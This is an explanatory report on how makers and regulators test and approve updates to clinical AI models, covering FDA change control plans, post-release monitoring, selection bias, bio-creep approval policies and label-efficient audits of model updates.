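Generative models make it harder to decide what testing is enough, because a maker may use one language model to judge another's answers and to choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for these judge models, and proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of each update a judge model selects. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that makers could repeat benchmark tests on modified generative devices, but it did not specify the evidence needed for an update selected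 by a judge model.

### Knowing which version is in use

An ordinary clearance creates a public record of a new version, but an update made under a change control plan may leave only a change in the instructions. The FDA recommends that makers describe each update, the data behind it and the device's current performance in the device's labelling. A new version normally needs a new device identifier. The agency also wants the public summary of the original authorisation to describe the plan.

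Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans had all four elements they looked for in the public documents: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. Of the plans that described how users would learn of an update, 70% relied at least partly on labelling or instructions. Only 30% included writing to users directly, and 33% included a notice in the software. Hospital staff who do not reread the instructions could easily miss a change.

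This is a problem for customers who need to test a new version themselves, such as tuberculosis programmes that may have to reset their thresholds. Under the plan, the maker can release an update once its own tests pass, without knowing each customer's threshold. Customers could test the update before switching if the maker notified them directly before release and let them stay on the old version for a while.

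The FDA suggests that makers also consider when they would return devices to an earlier version, as airlines did in the A320 recall.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for change control plans. Khan and Saeed explain that under these principles, makers should define their planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. The principles give companies a common approach, but each regulator still decides on the applications it receives.

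EU medical device law has no equivalent to the FDA's change control plans. Approval bodies oversee changes instead, together with the maker's own quality system. The closest match is the AI Act's exception for changes planned in the initial assessment, but Khan and Saeed point out that the Act does not specify how much detail a maker must give. A company that sells the same model in the US and the EU may therefore be able to send a retrained version to American hospitals before European ones.

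### AEGIS and monitoring after release

The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices after an update but leaves them to decide how large a decline in performance should trigger a new version or a return to an old one. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose software that makes these decisions by fixed rules. When new patient data arrive, AEGIS retrains the model, tests it on a reserved set of patients, and checks whether the new data differ from the old. It then approves the new version, approves it conditionally, sends it for clinical review, or rejects it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in use.

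The researchers tried this on a model that predicts sepsis, whose first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. They disturbed the data in different ways to produce each outcome:

| Disturbance | Sensitivity of the new version | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data came from another hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| Data from another hospital contaminated the training set | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
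| Extreme distortion of 100 records | 69.7% | Approval | Yes |
| Corruption of 25,000 records | 42.8% | Rejection | Yes |

The researchers chose the disturbances to trigger particular decisions, so these results are weak evidence of whether the rules are good. AEGIS sent the version with 70.2% sensitivity for review because its sensitivity had fallen too far below the first version's, but then approved a version with an even lower sensitivity of 69.7%. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative, and a maker would have to justify its own.

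A second test used real differences between two hospitals. With batches of at least 500 patients, AEGIS detected every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. A small clinic might take a long time to collect data from that many patients. The method also detects only changes in the incoming data, so it would miss a change in how those data relate to the disease.

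Still, judging the new and old versions separately is useful. If the new version is good and the old one is failing, the maker has a reason to hurry. If AEGIS rejects the new version and also raises an alarm about the old one, the hospital has no safe version to install. A change control plan cannot help then, and the hospital needs a workaround or has to stop using the model.

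## Statistical tests for accepting a model update

No reviewer checks a retrained model before a maker releases it under a change control plan, so the pass mark in the plan's modification protocol has to separate real improvements from lucky test scores. Worse models reach patients if the mark is too low, and the old flaws stay in use if it is too high. The thresholds in AEGIS were illustrative, but statisticians have proposed other rules and measured their error rates.

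### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually train several candidate models and keep the one with the best score. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates on the same 1,000 scans. Each candidate disagrees with the old model on 100 scans and is as likely as the old model to be right about them, so none is better. By luck alone, a typical candidate will finish about ten scans, or one percentage point, ahead of or behind the old model. But the developer keeps the best of the 20, which will finish about 19 scans ahead on average.

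| Candidates tested | Average apparent gain of the best one | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 0 |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 0 |

This is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. The table assumes that each candidate's luck is independent. Real candidates tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.

Testing the winner on 1,000 new scans would remove the bias, but labelled scans are expensive, so makers have a reason to reuse them. IMVARIA validated both versions of Fibresolve on the same 300 patients. Such reuse can cause a milder form of the same bias if developers use what they learn from the first test to design the next version.

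### Bio-creep

Even without selection bias, a series of individually acceptable updates can slowly make a model worse. Drug researchers call a similar problem in drug trials bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before it.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same problem in medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. If the measures are sensitivity and specificity and the margin is five points, an update that loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity is acceptable. So is a second update that gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. After both updates, the model is 1.25 points worse on each measure.

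They simulated six approval policies. In one simulation, the developer's models gradually got worse in this way. In another, the models improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better.

| Policy | Approves an update if | Final sensitivity, worsening models | Final sensitivity, alternating models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Always | Not shown | 71.1% |
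| Baseline | It is acceptable compared with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | It is acceptable compared with the model in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | It is acceptable compared with every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but with more room for error after clear improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset led to bio-creep in the first simulation. Baseline did badly in the second because the models had improved well beyond the original, so an update much worse than the current model could still pass. BAC and BABR did well in both.

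#### The two error measures

The bad approval count (BAC) is the expected number of times, within a window of recent steps, that the approved model is an unacceptable replacement for any model approved earlier. The policy kept this number below 0.2 over a window of 15 steps. Each test uses up part of the permitted error, and that part becomes available again once the test drops out of the window. With an endless window, none of it would become available again, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

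BABR, which stands for bad approval and benchmark ratios, tolerates more mistakes if the model is clearly improving. A benchmark is an approved model that has beaten the previous benchmark on at least one measure without getting worse on any. The first ratio is

bad approvals in the window / (1 + new benchmarks in the window)

The numerator of the second ratio is the number of mistaken benchmarks instead of bad approvals. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals, because a maker could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

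#### The cost of caution

These policies approve good updates more slowly. In a simulation where the developer kept retraining on more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under BAC and BABR and 92.2% under Blind, because patients would have had a worse model for longer under BAC and BABR while the evidence built up.

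Both policies also assume that a model that is better today will stay better. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, BAC averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, worse than the 71.2% from never updating. They doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. One option they suggest is a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

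#### When conditions change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method that learns how cautious to be. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update to using no model at all. After each batch of new cases, it multiplies each strategy's weight by

exp(−λ × average loss on the batch)

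where λ sets how fast it learns, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Strategies that have recently done badly therefore lose influence. The software can also abstain from a prediction at a fixed cost. If conditions change only by a limited amount between steps, the expected average loss stays below the cost of abstaining plus a margin.

Feng tested this on records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Each quarter, a simulated developer retrained a model that predicted deaths. Over ten years, the loss of a locked model rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The new method kept the average loss at around 0.08, though approving every update would have done slightly better, at 0.075. The hospital data had randomly shifted dates, which can hide changes over time, so Feng also tested the method on Yelp reviews. A locked model's average error in predicting the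 reviews' star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, and the method did almost as well as the best fixed strategy.

The method needs a correct answer for every monitored case, which hospitals often cannot get quickly. It also deploys a weighted blend of versions that changes with each batch, so a regulator would have no single version to certify and would have to approve the method itself.

### BRIDGE

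*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) presents a newer rule designed to address selection bias. It defines a false improvement as an accepted update that does no better than the old model on data reserved for checking. Under the simplest rule, which accepts any update that scores higher on the test data, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements across five collections of datasets. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when it was more than two points.

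BRIDGE uses labelled data the maker already has:

1. It divides the test data into three parts.
2. It chooses the best candidate on two parts and compares it with the current model on the third, then repeats this until each part has served once as the test. This is called cross-fitting.
3. It pools the three comparisons and resamples them at random 20,000 times, calculating the gain each time. This is called bootstrapping.
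4. It finds the gain that 95% of the resamples exceed, and accepts the update only if that gain is more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or half a point.
5. If the update passes, BRIDGE chooses the best candidate again, this time on all three parts, and installs it.

Passing the test does not guarantee that the installed candidate is better, because it can differ from the ones in the comparisons. But the results on the reserved data were good. In this table, an update is worthwhile if it gained more than half a point on those data.

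| Collection | False improvements, simple rule | False improvements, BRIDGE | Share of the simple rule's worthwhile updates that BRIDGE kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% | 42% |
| Synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% | 55% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% | 80% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 14 datasets from OpenML, a public library | 25.6% | 1.0% | 34% |

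BRIDGE rejected between 20% and 66% of the worthwhile updates that the simple rule accepted. Each rejection would keep the worse model in service, at least until the maker had more data. A modified t-test that also separates choosing from judging was less strict. On the 11 new datasets, it accepted about 30 worthwhile updates per 100 decisions, compared with BRIDGE's 25, and 2.3% of the updates it accepted were false improvements. A maker more worried about leaving flaws in place might reasonably prefer it.

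Cross-fitting, the part designed to remove selection bias, mattered less than one might expect. Used alone, the bootstrap bound reduced false improvements the most, except on the clinical tasks, where the half-point margin did equally well. Cross-fitting was more useful when there were many candidates. On the two-class OpenML datasets, with 11,249 candidates, it reduced the false improvement rate from 9.2% to 3.4%.

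#### The clinical test

The retrospective clinical test used existing records and surveys and did not follow patients whose care depended on the updates. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, and none was a false improvement. But the tasks came from only six sources, and when Sunaryono treated each source as one observation, BRIDGE's advantage over the simple rule was not statistically significant. The test was also a second attempt, using a different measure, after an earlier run on the same tasks failed one of its preset conditions.

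Many of the updates may have had little in common with repairing a medical device. The starting model flagged only patients with an estimated risk of 50% or more, but the scoring treated one detected case as worth four false alarms, which calls for a threshold of 20%. Part of the gain therefore came from lowering a badly chosen threshold. After the accepted updates, the models flagged 386 patients per 1,000, up from 98.

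All the tests used models for tabular data, such as decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks. Sunaryono leaves large general models and deep learning on raw images to later work, so the results may not apply to a product like Transpara or to a language model.

### Testing only the cases where the versions disagree

If the old and new versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that case cannot change the difference in accuracy between them. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this to save on labelling by running both versions on the same incoming cases and having experts check only a sample of those where the answers differ.

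Suppose two versions of a chest X-ray tool each say whether a lung has collapsed. On 10,000 X-rays they disagree about 400, or 4%. The maker wants to be confident that accuracy has not fallen by more than one point. Radiologists check 100 of the 400, chosen at random, and find that the new version is right about 55 and the old one about 45. The estimated change in accuracy is

4% × (55 − 45) / 100 = +0.4 points

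with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. A fall of more than one point is therefore very unlikely. If the radiologists had checked X-rays at random from all 10,000, only about one in 25 would have been a disagreement, and they would have needed about 2,500 to get the same precision.

If the versions had disagreed about only 50 of the 10,000, nobody would have needed to check any, because even if the new version were wrong about all 50, accuracy would have fallen by only half a point.

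Balachandran's method is more demanding than this calculation, because its conclusions stay valid even if the maker checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they are good enough. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the audits of safe updates needed no labels. Where the versions disagreed more often, the method needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labeling cases at random. It caught 651 of 660 updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points, and raised no false alarms.

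Most of the updates approved without labels changed almost nothing, such as those that stored a model's parameters with less precision. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so a test that requires few changes overall cannot approve it. Approving an improved model will usually require some labels.

The experts also must not choose cases because the outcome was bad. If a hospital checked disagreements only after complaints, its sample would be biased and the guarantee would no longer hold. This matters for known flaws because people often discover them through complaints.

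Balachandran says the method can also rule out bio-creep if the maker divides one error budget among all future updates. This limits the chance of ever passing an update that exceeds the tolerance. But losses within the tolerance could still add up, so the maker would also need to compare each update with the original or the best earlier version.

### What the tests leave out

Rare but severe failures are hard to rule out with a test of ordinary size. If 1,800 test cases contain no severe failure, the 95% confidence limit on the true rate is still about one in 600. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a maker would need about 300,000 cases without a failure. The score can give severe errors more weight, but this raises the cost of testing. If the worst error counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, Balachandran's method passes an update without labels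 only if the old and new versions disagree 100 times less often than they could if all errors counted equally.

Balachandran's guarantees also do not cover open-ended text that a person or another model has to judge. Two summaries of a patient's history can differ in every sentence and both be correct, so nearly every case would count as a disagreement. The guarantees do cover language models that sort text into fixed categories, and the tests included 70 updates to small models of this kind.

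A flaw that one in a million ordinary requests would trigger hardly affects the average score, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. Security repairs therefore need separate tests in which people try to break the system, like those the EAC planned for voting machines.

If the test data contain no examples of a flaw, a version that fixes it may score no better than one that doesn't. Testing each group of patients separately can help, but only for groups that somebody has thought to define. Small groups also make it hard to prove that an update is safe. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a method that keeps the old model unless the new one passes in every group. In one of its experiments, no proposed update passed, so the old model stayed in place.

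### A rule for repairing a rare flaw

Suppose a chest X-ray tool usually misses a collapsed lung when the patient has a particular type of chest drain, and these cases are one X-ray in 1,000. A perfect repair would raise overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A rule that requires a gain of 0.5 points would reject the repair, and a larger test set would make the rejection more certain. A few trivial new errors elsewhere could even lower overall accuracy, although the repair might prevent deaths.

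A better rule would require a clear improvement on the flaw and allow only a small possible loss elsewhere. This fits Feng and colleagues' definition of an acceptable update if performance on the flaw is one of the measures. As in a change control plan, the maker should set the pass marks in advance and compare the new version with both the one in use and the original.

For example, the maker might collect 200 X-rays that trigger the flaw and keep them out of the training data. The old version gets 40 right and the new one gets 180. On 10,000 ordinary X-rays, the two versions disagree about 40, so accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 0.4 percentage points. Any new mistakes must be among those 40, so radiologists can check them all, and a single severe new mistake could be enough to block the release.

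*Where Did the Update Go?* takes a similar approach, in which the maker declares before training which kinds of case the update may affect and then tests how often decisions change in other cases. A narrow repair should pass this sort of test easily because it leaves most answers unchanged. Finding enough examples of the flaw may be harder. A hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year will see this flaw about 20 times, so the maker would need a year's cases from ten such hospitals to collect 200. Until then, a warning to have a radiologist read every X-ray that shows the drain would protect patients better than waiting for the repair.
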